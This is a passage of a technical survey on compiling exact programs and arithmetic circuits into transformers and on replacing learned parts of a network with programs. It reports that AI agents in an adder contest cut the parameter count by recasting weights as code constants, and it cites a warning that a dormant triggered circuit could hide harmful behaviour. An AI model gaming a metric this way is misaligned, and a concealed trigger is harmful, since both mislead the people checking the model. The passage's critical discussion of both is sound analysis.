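Every position has a 1 in its "one" column, so every query gives each bit a score of 100 and the start marker a score of 50. The softmax, which turns scores into weights, compares e¹⁰⁰ with e⁵⁰. Each bit gets a weight of 1/4 and the marker gets about 5 × 10⁻²³, which is zero for practical purposes. A second matrix, with a single 1, tells the head to read "is_one" and write to "share":

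```
0  1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4       0       0.75
0  1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4       1       0.75
0  1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4   ×   0   =   0.75
0  1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4       1       0.75
0  1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4       1       0.75
```

**Filling in parity.** The last feed-forward layer has four hidden units, h1 to h4. These are the non-zero parts of its two matrices:

```
W1       h1   h2   h3   h4
share     4    4    4    4
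one       0   -1   -2   -3

W2       parity
h1          1
h2         -2
h3          2
h4         -2
```

With a share of 0.75, the hidden units are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1. For strings with zero, one, two, three or four 1s, the same layer gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the network is right on all 16 possible inputs. Tracr would instead sort the share into ranges and look up an answer for each range. That takes more hidden units, but small rounding errors don't change the answer.

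The network is designed only for strings of exactly four bits, and its output doesn't flag strings of other lengths. For 11111, the share of 1s is 1 and the output is 0, even though the string has an odd number of 1s. For 11100, the output is 0.4, when it should be 1.

A different head can handle varying lengths. It attends equally to the start marker and to every 1, and outputs the weight on the marker. That weight is 1/(1 + w) for w ones, so a feed-forward layer can recover the count, up to a maximum the programmer chooses. But the weights get closer together as the count grows. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, some neighbouring counts become indistinguishable by the time the count reaches about 200.

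### Limits of the compiler

RASP lets a programmer select positions that meet either of two conditions, but Tracr doesn't support this. A head could add the two conditions' scores, but a position that meets both would score 200 and a position that meets only one would score 100, so the softmax would give nearly all the weight to positions that meet both. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of weights for a single head avoids this problem. The programmer can instead combine the variables in an earlier layer, but this requires a separate direction for every pair of values.

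Compiled networks also waste space, because each variable keeps its directions through every layer. To shrink them, Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled weights and trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are x's, this reduced the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance.

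The result for a sorting program was more troubling, because the compressed network sorted almost perfectly but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. The original encoded each item's destination using a separate direction for each possible value, and the compressed network seems to have used a single number instead. Even this restricted kind of training can change a specified mechanism while barely affecting its test score, and the program is then no longer a reliable guide to how the network will behave on untested inputs.

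### Loops

*ALTA* (2024) presents a language and compiler that add loops. A transformer compiled this way runs the same layers repeatedly, and the number of runs can depend on the input. A parity program can therefore move along a string and flip a stored bit at every 1, without distinguishing between large counts. *ALTA* includes programs for parity and addition that work on inputs of any length, and a solution to SCAN, a test of combining familiar commands in new ways. It has limited support for numerical calculation and can't represent probabilities over possible outputs, which language models produce.

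Other looped transformers take the program as input, so the same weights can run any program. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues divide the input into instructions, memory and a working area with a counter that marks the current instruction. Each pass through the layers carries out one instruction and updates the whole input for the next pass. Their network can run on a single type of instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. Any program can be written using only SUBLEQ, but it will often be very long. *Loom*, a later looped design, has several types of instruction and a compiler for C. Its memory stays the same size however long a program runs.

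### An interpreter that generates its own trace

Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) announced a transformer from March 2026 that runs C programs for millions of steps and stores its working memory in the text it generates. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains the design. The weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which compilers can translate C. To add 3 and 5, the network receives instructions to push 3, push 5, add and output. It then generates a trace of the calculation, token by token, in which 3, 5 and 8 appear in turn. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

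The network is mostly an ordinary transformer, with seven layers and vectors of 36 numbers. Going by the published code, its layers together have about 63,500 weights. Unusually, each layer has 18 attention heads, so every query and key has only two numbers.

A transformer can't edit tokens it has already produced, so reading memory means finding the earlier token that stored a value at the right address. A value stored at address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a request for address i has the query (i, 1). The score is

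2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when the address j equals the requested address i. For a request to address 5, addresses 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. The head then takes only the value with the highest score, whereas a standard head would average all the values. Other heads keep running totals, such as the current place in the program, by averaging all the changes so far and multiplying by the number of tokens.

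A head normally compares its query with every earlier key, so the millionth token takes about a million comparisons. Keys with two numbers are points on a plane, and the highest-scoring key is the point farthest in the query's direction. That point always lies on the *convex hull*, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. Percepta's software stores the hull in a structure it can search by repeatedly narrowing the range. The number of comparisons at step t then grows with log t, reaching about 20 for a million points.

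Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and millions of correct steps in a single run. A compiled Sudoku solver solved every test puzzle, including very hard ones, and took under three minutes on a famously difficult one. Conventional Sudoku programs usually need less than a second, so the compiled solver has a speed advantage only over other transformers.

Percepta's post included code for the network's architecture, but not the weights or the code that generates them. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how a software architect and an AI coding agent worked from the post's description to build a network with 12 instructions and 964 parameters in about a day and a half. On every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, the network's trace matched a conventional interpreter's token for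 token. Memory lookups were 35 times faster than a full scan at 50,000 entries, consistent with the claim that lookup time grows logarithmically.

The rebuild also raised a doubt about the explanation that the convex hull makes the search fast. Keys of the form (2j, −j²) all lie on a parabola, so they are all on the hull, and restricting the search to the hull eliminates none of them. The search is fast because the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, so comparing two points is enough to discard part of the range.

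The 12-instruction version was far from full WebAssembly, which has about 200 instructions, and it wasn't used to check Percepta's speed figures. In *llm-as-computer*, oaustegard later extended it to 55 instructions and ran programs of more than a million steps. Percepta has since published code for compiling programs into weights.

It is less clear whether any of this beats calling an ordinary interpreter. Tzamos argues that calculation inside the model is more transparent because every step appears in the trace, but an ordinary interpreter can log its steps too. The account at austegard.com suggests that the advantage may be the ability to train a model through the calculation. However, Percepta's heads pick a single best key, and that choice provides no usable gradient for training. Training through it would need a softer version, such as the one Tzamos proposes, which averages over the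 few best keys.

### An adder with five parameters

A mechanism for one task can be much smaller than an interpreter. In AdderBoard, a public contest that Papailiopoulos maintains, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits. The network must generate its answer one token at a time, and the surrounding code cannot contain logic specific to addition.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a five-parameter entry that an AI agent designed in eight minutes. It has one attention layer with two heads. The heads use a position signal that repeats every 11 places, the distance between matching digits when a single symbol separates two ten-digit numbers. The network uses the digits it has already produced to handle carrying. It got all 10,010 additions right with each of three random seeds.

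The count of five leaves out the fixed position signals, which the contest doesn't count, and the knowledge of addition that went into choosing the architecture. In the next session, agents reduced the official count to one by rewriting four weights as constants in the code. They disclosed the loophole, and Ganesan restored the count to five by counting constants that act as weights.

Ten thousand random sums are also a weak test of exactness, because there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of numbers and the hard ones are rare. A carry that passes through six columns in a row, each summing to 9, occurs in only about one random sum in 550,000. The contest adds ten edge cases, including the longest carries, but someone would still have to work through the weights, as with parity above, to be sure that every sum is correct.

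### What an exact construction guarantees

An exact construction proves that suitable weights exist. It also lets someone know in advance how the network behaves throughout its scope, including on untested inputs, which matters more for the predictability of a larger system. Tzamos says of the Sudoku solver that if the compiled program is correct, the transformer's execution of it is too. Any bug in the program also carries over to the transformer.

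The guarantee holds only while the numbers are precise enough. The 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million, which is 4,096². If Percepta's score formula ran directly in this format, the right address could get the same score as its neighbours beyond address 4,096. In the 64-bit format, this would happen only beyond address 90 million.

Training sometimes finds exact solutions as well, at least for small tasks. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained a 57-parameter transformer from random weights, and it also got all 10,010 of the contest's sums right. But that took a dozen changes to the architecture, starting from a version with 242 parameters. When trained to run programs, the austegard.com network learned to fetch both numbers for an addition but couldn't add them reliably. At best, it got 39 of 50 traces perfect. Weiss and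 colleagues had more success on a counting task, where they trained a transformer with the attention patterns from a RASP program as extra targets. It reached 99.9% accuracy.

None of these networks can read or write ordinary language. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, because nobody can write one by hand in any programming language. The five-parameter adder needs its digits in a fixed format, and it can't find two prices in an email or determine that they should be added. Language models can do both, so researchers have tried connecting compiled circuits to them.

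## Adding exact circuits to pretrained language models

An exact circuit can run alongside a language model, serve as a pattern for the model to imitate, or become part of the model's own weights. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with arithmetic.

### Running the circuit alongside

In *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (2023), Weng, Zhu and colleagues ran compiled transformers alongside ordinary language models, a combination they called Neural Comprehension. They used Tracr to compile small networks for tasks such as parity, reversing text, addition and subtraction. At each step, either the language model or a compiled network supplies the next token.

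The language model scores every possible token between 0 and 1. A compiled network gives 1 to a single token and 0 to the rest. The system joins the two lists and picks the largest entry of

(language model's scores, β × compiled network's scores)

where β is 1 when the compiled network is switched on and 0 otherwise. The language model's scores stay below 1, so the compiled network determines the token whenever it is on. For 364425 − 216582, the language model alone may answer 148843, and the subtraction network corrects this to 147843.

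Weng and colleagues tested problems of length 1 to 40, with 1,000 at each length. They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on lengths 10 to 20. It did well in that range but worse on shorter and longer problems, while the compiled networks were near-perfect at all lengths. For sums, the length counts every character, including the plus sign, so the longest ones add a 20-digit number to a 19-digit one. These are also the longest sums the compiled adder can handle, because it has a window of 40 symbols.

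GPT-3.5's average accuracy across five standard collections of ordinary word problems rose only slightly, from 81.20% to 81.29%. The gain was much larger on problems with very long numbers.

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) object that it is unclear what the method gains over running ordinary code, since hand-written rules decide when the compiled network takes over. Once a rule finds a sum, one line of Python gives the same answer for numbers of any length. The compiled adder took a trained engineer 48 hours to write. Weng and colleagues reply that their system needs no outside interpreter, works with models too small to write code, and lets training signals pass through the whole network. These can be good engineering reasons to use the system, but none makes its answers more reliable than Python's.

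Other designs build the calculating part into the model. *IGC* (2025) adds a calculator module that is nearly perfect on a standard arithmetic benchmark. Its results are only approximate for numbers larger than the size chosen in training, and the paper recommends an external tool when those calculations must be accurate. Bie and colleagues cite OccamLLM, a 2024 system by Dugan and colleagues that aims to do exact arithmetic in a single generation step. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* proposes giving a model memory, registers and a library of compiled programs that training can adjust, but the work so far is a feasibility study on simple tasks.

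### Training the model to imitate the circuit

Vergara-Browne and Soto removed the need for a router by training GPT-2-large, a model from 2019, to reproduce a compiled network's intermediate values in its own residual stream. Their training objective adds three terms with equal weight:

- the error on the task's answers
- the mismatch, layer by layer, between the compiled network's residual stream and a linear projection of GPT-2's
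- the change in GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text

During training, they swapped everything in the residual stream outside the projection with the same part from another example to prevent a bypass. Only the projected part still carried information about the current problem.

On familiar problems, the method got 95.0% of sums right and more than 99% on two other tasks, counting x's and checking brackets. The bracket task requires only that each type of bracket balances, so "[(])" is valid. Perplexity on unrelated text barely changed. Fine-tuning without imitation did slightly better on all three tasks, but the results on unfamiliar inputs were mixed:

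| Test | Imitation | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, an additional type | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Sums with carries that set off further carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Four-digit sums | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |

These figures come from one training run per method and task. The compiled programs also could not handle some of the tests, so not every failure was due to poor imitation. The results on carries are better evidence about imitation, because an adder that is correct at a given length handles every carry at that length.

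The program's guarantee follows from its compiled weights, but training copies only the values those weights produce on the training examples, so the imitation doesn't inherit the guarantee. Many networks match those values closely but differ on other inputs, and the training objective doesn't single out the one that adds correctly. Vergara-Browne and Soto found that noise in the projected part damaged answers much more than noise in random directions, so the model does use the copied values. On inputs very unlike the training data, however, it no longer seems to compute them correctly. By the propagation rule of Rocha and colleagues, every part of this system on the path to the answer is fitted.

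### Imitation with a finite list of cases

A model trained to imitate an exact procedure can be guaranteed correct if someone can check every input it will ever receive. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, made this possible for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reads images as well as text. The model does pencil-and-paper arithmetic on a picture of a sheet of paper. At each step, it receives an image of just three cells, such as two digits and a carry, and outputs a digit, a new carry and the next operation. Ordinary code lays out the problem, moves the view and writes down the outputs.

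There are only 2,446 possible views, and after training the model got all of them right on the laptop that ran it. No other information passes between steps, so a model that is right on every view is right on problems of any length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and also proved that no finite set of tests would be enough if each step could read the earlier ones, as in a written chain of reasoning.

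Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in a comparison that included sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of 20-digit numbers. Current frontier models came close, with 217 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 216 for Claude Opus 5.5, and did far better than the 2025 models that Bie and colleagues tested. Sketchpad mainly adds predictability, since GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones.

The guarantee covers the steps if the ordinary code around them is correct, but it doesn't cover turning a question into a calculation. A version trained to decide for itself when to use the sheet wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems. Its score on new problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, also fell by 5.8 percentage points. Calculation is also slow. A division to ten decimal places typically took seven seconds. The objection to Neural Comprehension applies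 here too, because code that can manage the sheet could also do the calculation.

### Writing the circuit into the weights

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) calculated the weights of an arithmetic circuit and added them to two pretrained models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without training. When the text reaches an expression such as "5284 + -57 =", the circuit switches on and raises the scores of the correct tokens. It then switches off, and the model continues the text.

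Tracr's weights would not work in these models, because the models rescale their vectors before each attention or feed-forward step:

normalized entry = entry / √(average of all squared entries)

The divisor depends on everything else in the vector, so the circuit's designer can't know it in advance. The resulting factor varies more than 250-fold, so a stored 7 might arrive as 0.07 for one token and 17.5 for another. The layers also have no constant terms to compare a value against. Sah proves that no single feed-forward layer of this kind can test whether a number exceeds a threshold at every possible scale.

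The solution starts by storing a constant 1 beside each number. Normalization multiplies both by the same unknown factor λ, so their ratio stays the same (for example, 7λ/λ = 7). The circuit then has to divide the scaled number by the scaled 1, using layers that have no division operation.

A hidden unit in these models multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through the function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the constant arrives as r and the number as v. Sah gives each unit its own scale s, so that it computes

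SiLU(−s·r) × (−s·v) = (v/r) × t²/(1 + eᵗ), where t = s·r

Each unit therefore outputs the ratio v/r times a factor that peaks near t = 2.2 and fades on either side. Each scale s is 1.73 times the one before, so the factors of all the units add up to almost the same total whatever λ is. A fixed output weight scales that total to 1.

For example, when r is 1, about 87% of the total comes from the units with s = 1, 1.73, 3.00 and 5.21. If normalization makes everything 9.03 times larger, the same four contributions come from the units with s = 0.11, 0.19, 0.33 and 0.58. If the range of scales is wide enough, the spacing causes an error of less than 0.001%. A digit from another token has a different λ, so the circuit moves that token's constant along with the digit and divides again.

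The circuit also needs space in the model's vectors to store its numbers. Both models use vectors of 2,560 entries, and they use every direction to some extent when processing ordinary text. When Sah cleared space inside Granite's existing vectors, the circuit still worked, but the model's perplexity on text rose from 14.3 to 1,743. Sah therefore lengthened the vectors, by 1,140 entries in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The original weights don't read the new entries, but the new entries change the average in the normalization formula. In Granite, this would make the original values about √(3,700/2,560) = 1.2 times too large after normalization, so Sah scaled those values down by the same factor. Without this correction, perplexity roughly doubles.

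### How well the written circuit works

Sah's main test has 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications with numbers of up to six digits. The circuit produced the right tokens in 99.17% of cases on Granite and 100% on Qwen. In the abstract, Sah compares these figures with 42.2% and 61.7% for the same models after fine-tuning on 12,800 examples, but the fine-tuning figures come from a separate test with a different measure. The table lists the two tests separately.

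| | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Main test: tokens the circuit controls | 99.17% | 100% |
| Main test: the whole number as written | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Main test: unmodified model | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Separate test: with the circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Separate test: fine-tuned model | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Separate test: unmodified model | 24.7% | 73.7% |

The circuit does far better on both measures. However, fine-tuning made Qwen worse, which suggests that this baseline was weak. Vergara-Browne and Soto got 99.7% on familiar sums by fine-tuning a much older model, though on an easier task.

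The gap between the first two rows arises after the circuit switches off. For 5284 − 57, the circuit wrote the correct answer, 5227, but Granite then added two more digits, apparently copied from the question, to make 522784.

Numerical precision accounts for the rest of Granite's errors. An error of 0.5 in a column total can change a carry. In 32-bit arithmetic, Sah's bound puts the error below 0.15 for every total up to 81. In bfloat16, which these models normally use, the worst-case error at 81 is 1.43, and correct carries are guaranteed only for totals up to 28. Running just the circuit in 32-bit arithmetic raised Granite's score to 100%. Compressing the circuit's weights to 8 or 4 bits, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs, broke the circuit. The model's original weights still work after such compression, so anyone compressing the model has to leave the circuit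 uncompressed.

An early version showed that a correct circuit can still harm the system if it writes answers in a format the model doesn't expect. The circuit wrote one digit per token, but Granite's tokenizer normally groups up to three digits into a token. On 60 problems from GSM8K, Granite's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 36.7%. In 18 of the 19 problems it newly got wrong, the circuit's arithmetic was correct. For example, Granite read 6 and 4 as 6.4, or followed a correct 1250 with "Wait, that's wrong". The unmodified model reacted the same way when Sah gave it separate digits. Writing answers in Granite's usual groups of digits raised accuracy to 70%.

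The circuit stayed off for all 11,134 inputs that should not have triggered it, including ordinary text and near misses such as dates, code and longer chains of operations. If future inputs resemble those in the test, the true rate of false triggers is probably below 0.03%. General ability did not decline either, as accuracy across 4,392 questions on reasoning and long documents rose by 0.46 points on Granite and 0.23 on Qwen.

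The circuit has only 1.33 million non-zero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, less than 0.06% of either model. Storing the lengthened matrices in full would still roughly double Granite's memory use and more than double Qwen's, because most of the new space holds zeros. Sah avoids this by running the circuit as a separate sparse part:

| | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, unmodified | 6.83 GiB | 7.94 GiB |
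| Memory, full matrices | 13.55 GiB | 19.09 GiB |
| Memory, sparse circuit | 7.89 GiB | 10.65 GiB |
| Time to read 2,048 tokens, unmodified | 96 ms | 291 ms |
| Time to read 2,048 tokens, sparse circuit | 130 ms | 434 ms |

Running the circuit in 32-bit arithmetic takes even longer, at 215 and 525 milliseconds. The circuit slows the model on all text, including text without any sums, whereas an external calculator adds almost no time until the model calls it. Sah's comparison included a Python program that recognized the expressions and computed the answers, and it scored 100%. Sah thinks built-in circuits are mainly useful where a model isn't allowed to run outside code.

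Sah also warns that a circuit with no effect until its trigger appears could hide harmful behaviour. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it, so Sah recommends inspecting the weights of downloaded models for unexpected dimensions and isolated blocks.

### Compiling a learned component

An exact circuit can reproduce a learned model instead of a hand-written rule. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small story generator and compiled it into Qwen3.5-0.8B. Because bfloat16 represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, they restricted the generator to small whole-number calculations during training. The compiled version matched the original character for character in 300-character tests. A faithful copy also reproduces the original's errors, and the generator predicts the next character correctly only 76% of the time.

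They compare LM² with QwenPU, a project by Divyansh Agrawal that compiled a processor into Qwen3.5-4B and ran a different story generator on it as a program. QwenPU needs about 25,000 of the large model's tokens for each character of a story, while LM² needs one. But LM² predicts text less well, and its file is 18.1 GB, roughly ten times the size of the 0.8B model alone.

In LM², the language model Qwen does the routing by deciding whether a message asks for a story. In the test, it recognized all 30 story requests but also sent 4 of 30 other messages to the story generator, including requests for a haiku and for facts about the Eiffel Tower. Sah's circuit, which tests for an exact pattern, made no such errors, but it misses many sums that a person would recognize.

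### What stays outside the scope

| System | Within scope | Outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Comprehension | Sums and differences of whole numbers, up to 40 characters | Decimals and negative results |
| Sketchpad | The four basic operations, square roots and greatest common divisors, at any length | Choosing the right calculation for a question |
| Sah's six-digit circuit | Adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers, including negative ones | Division, decimals, and products of numbers with more than seven digits between them |

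Vergara-Browne and Soto's imitation has no row because nobody can say in advance where it will be right.

Sah has built versions for up to eight digits, and circuits for logical expressions and the parity of five bits, which passed every test. A separate divider got all 10,000 test problems right in 32-bit arithmetic but only 56.1% in bfloat16.

Phrasing limits the six-digit circuit as much as the choice of operations does. The circuit doesn't trigger on numbers with commas, dollar signs or units, or on expressions with brackets or more than one operation. It also doesn't trigger on "888+-25=" written without spaces, because the tokenizer merges the two signs. Across eight accepted formats, accuracy was 94.1% on Granite and 96.6% on Qwen.

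These limits help explain why exact arithmetic added so little on realistic problems. Across all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the circuit raised Granite's accuracy from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen's from 75.6% to 76.4%. On one problem, Granite wrote "3 dozen * $68 = $204". The multiplication is well within the circuit's range, but the dollar sign kept the circuit switched off.

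## Replacing parts of a trained network with programs

Sah's circuit added exact arithmetic to a language model and left the model's original mechanisms in place. A stricter test of whether people understand a learned part is to replace it with a hand-written program and see whether the network still works. Researchers have succeeded mostly with simple parts, and the network does about as well when some of those are removed without a replacement.

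### Curve detectors built by hand

An early attempt involved an image recognition network. InceptionV1, built by Google in 2014, has ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the earlier layers produce these responses. The first layers detect edges at particular angles, and later layers combine these into lines and slight curves. Each curve neuron adds up the lines that run along its curve. The ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, so one explanation covers them all.

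The researchers used this explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, without copying the original's. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, too many to choose individually without knowing the pattern. When they showed both networks drawings of curves in many sizes and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded much like the originals.

The imitation handled shape but was less robust to colour and texture than InceptionV1, because the explanation it was built from was about shape. This weakness could show up on a photograph of a patterned plate, but not in a test on plain drawn curves.

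### Addition on a clock

A complete explanation can give a rule for every input. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a small transformer that learned to do this with waves, a strategy that Nanda and colleagues worked out only afterwards, in 2023. In its ideal form, the strategy gives each possible answer c the score

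cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where a and b are the numbers to add, p is the modulus and k sets the wave's frequency. If p is prime and k is not a multiple of it, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer. The formula is therefore correct for every pair of numbers.

Some frequencies leave little room for error, however. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours, a gap that a small inaccuracy elsewhere in a network could erase. Adding a second wave with k = 10 widens the gap to 0.15.

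Anyone who can extract a program for a whole network in this way can also write "(a + b) mod p" and discard the network. Replacing one part of a model that does many other things is a different task.

### Fixed attention in translation

Attention heads are promising candidates for replacement because many of them follow simple patterns. In 2020, two groups tested this idea on machine translation. Translation transformers of that time had an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which generates the translation. *Self-attention* moves information within each half, and *cross-attention* moves it from the encoder to the decoder. Both groups measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

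In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) found that most learned attention heads concentrated on tokens close to the current position. They replaced the learned calculation with a fixed bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token. Whatever the tokens are, the one at the centre gets a weight of 0.40, its neighbours get 0.24 each, and those two positions away get 0.054 each.

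These are BLEU scores for four of their eight tests:

| Translation | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | One learned cross-attention head, the rest fixed or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (small dataset) | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| English to Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English to French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

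Hard-coding all the self-attention never lowered the score by more than 1.2 points. Hard-coding cross-attention as well raised the total loss to about 5 to 10 points. Hard-coded cross-attention uses the average ratio of sentence lengths to estimate which source position to attend to, but word order varies from sentence to sentence, so the word the decoder needs is often somewhere else. Using a single learned head in the last layer recovered most of the loss.

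Weiqiu You and colleagues also trained a model with no self-attention at all. Its English-to-Romanian score fell to 27.0, 6 points below the model with learned self-attention, whereas using fixed patterns lowered the score by only 0.1. The fixed patterns made translation only 6% faster.

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) fixes seven of the eight attention heads in each encoder layer. Three attend to the current, previous and next token respectively. The other four spread their attention over longer stretches of the sentence. For example, one covers everything from the start of the sentence up to two tokens back, weighting each token by the cube of its position. For the sixth token, it gives the first four tokens 1%, 8%, 27% and 64% of its attention.

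With 2.9 million training sentences, replacing seven of the eight learned heads with fixed patterns lowered English-to-German quality from 25.0 to 24.6. A model with only the one learned head scored 23.9. The fixed patterns did better than learned ones when training data was limited, raising Vietnamese-to-English quality from 26.2 to 29.2 on 133,000 sentences. A small dataset may not be enough for a model to learn that neighbouring words matter, and the fixed patterns supply that knowledge from the start.

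Fixed local patterns could weaken the model's ability to choose between meanings of an ambiguous word, because the deciding clue can be far away. Raganato and colleagues found that keeping one learned head made up for this.

Both groups trained their models with the fixed patterns already in place, so the other layers could adapt to them. Their results show that a translation model can learn to work with simple attention rules. Replacing heads in an already trained model is harder because the rest of the network was trained to use the old heads' outputs.

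### Writing a program for each head

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads in trained language models with Python programs. They used GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.2-3B and BERT-base, an older model that reads text in both directions. A language model wrote a program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in these four models.

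The researchers first run the target model on short, simple stories from the TinyStories collection and record where each head attends. They put a summary of the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights into a prompt for a second model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, which writes a function that takes a sentence and returns a grid of attention weights. They then score the function, show the second model the function's best and worst cases, and ask for one revision. Producing the whole library took fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150.

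The score compares the real grid A with the program's grid P, entry by entry:

overlap = Σ min(A, P) / Σ max(A, P)

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the previous one, while the program gives all of its attention to the first. Adding up the smaller of the two weights for each token gives 0.8, and adding up the larger gives 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or about 67%. In general, if the program puts a share d of the attention on the wrong tokens, the overlap is (1 − d)/(1 + d).

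Hayes and colleagues then matched every head with the best program in the library, including programs written for other heads. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, while BERT's heads were harder to imitate. By the formula above, an overlap of 69% means about 18% of the attention is in the wrong place, and 79% means about 12%. The paper's appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%).

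For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. Using each head's own program instead lowered the mean overlap to 46% and 28%, respectively. So the language model was not very good at explaining the particular head it was shown, and much of the success came from searching a large library of common patterns.

Many of the best matches attend mainly to the first token, a pattern researchers call an *attention sink*. Like Tracr's start marker, this token serves as a default target when a head has no other relevant token to attend to.

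A program replaces only the part of an attention head that determines which tokens it attends to. The head's learned weights still determine what information it copies from those tokens. In GPT-2-small, programs for a quarter of the heads would replace only those heads' query and key weights, which make up about 3% of the model. Some programs may also rely on learned components, because the language model could use spaCy, a software library that uses trained networks to identify parts of speech and grammatical relations.

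### Replacement compared with deletion

Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads with the highest overlap first. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16%. Replacing up to 30% or 40% made no significant difference on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning.

These results could mean that the programs do what the heads did, or that those heads mattered little to begin with. To tell which, the researchers deleted the same heads in the same order by setting their output to zero. If deleting the heads does no more harm than replacing them, the programs' success is not evidence that they captured anything useful.

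Replacing attention heads with programs gave lower perplexity than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, the two methods were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues infer that the first heads to be replaced or deleted are largely attention sinks, which a model barely needs.

The multiple-choice results were less favourable to replacement. Replacing heads gave nearly the same accuracy as deleting them until about half of the heads in GPT-2, or a third in TinyLlama, had been replaced or deleted. Perplexity is the more sensitive measure because it changes with any shift in the probability of the next token, while a multiple-choice score changes only when a different option ranks highest. Each question set also had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage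 points.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs almost completely capture the function of up to 30–40% of heads. The multiple-choice scores can't support this for GPT-2, because deleting those heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. The perplexity results are better evidence that the programs do something useful, at least on simple stories.

Another control shows that giving a head a bad program does more harm than deleting the head. When the researchers used programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical pattern for a head that attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. A head that attends to the wrong tokens adds information to the residual stream that disrupts later layers, whereas a deleted head adds nothing.

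Researchers can delete a head by setting its output to zero, or by substituting its average output or its output on some other text. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a finding by Li and Janson that the results of these methods can differ by a factor of three. Later layers may never normally receive zero, in which case zeroing the head would make the loss of its information look more harmful than it is. Beating the average output would be a harder test for the programs than beating zero, especially for attention sinks, whose output probably varies little.

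### Rewriting a layer in plain language

Feed-forward layers have been harder to replace. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Single neurons in such a layer often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a *transcoder*, a wider layer that imitates the original using 32,768 units, of which only 32 are active on any token.

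A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each unit, such as "male pronouns", based on text that activated the unit. Llama 3 8B used each description to estimate, from 0 to 10, how active the unit should be on a new passage. These estimates replaced the transcoder's own calculation of which units to activate, while its learned output weights stayed.

Using the transcoder alone raised Pythia's prediction error to the level of a version trained on a quarter of the data. When the descriptions controlled every unit, the error matched that of a version trained on 10–15% of the data, about the same as when the layer's output was set to zero.

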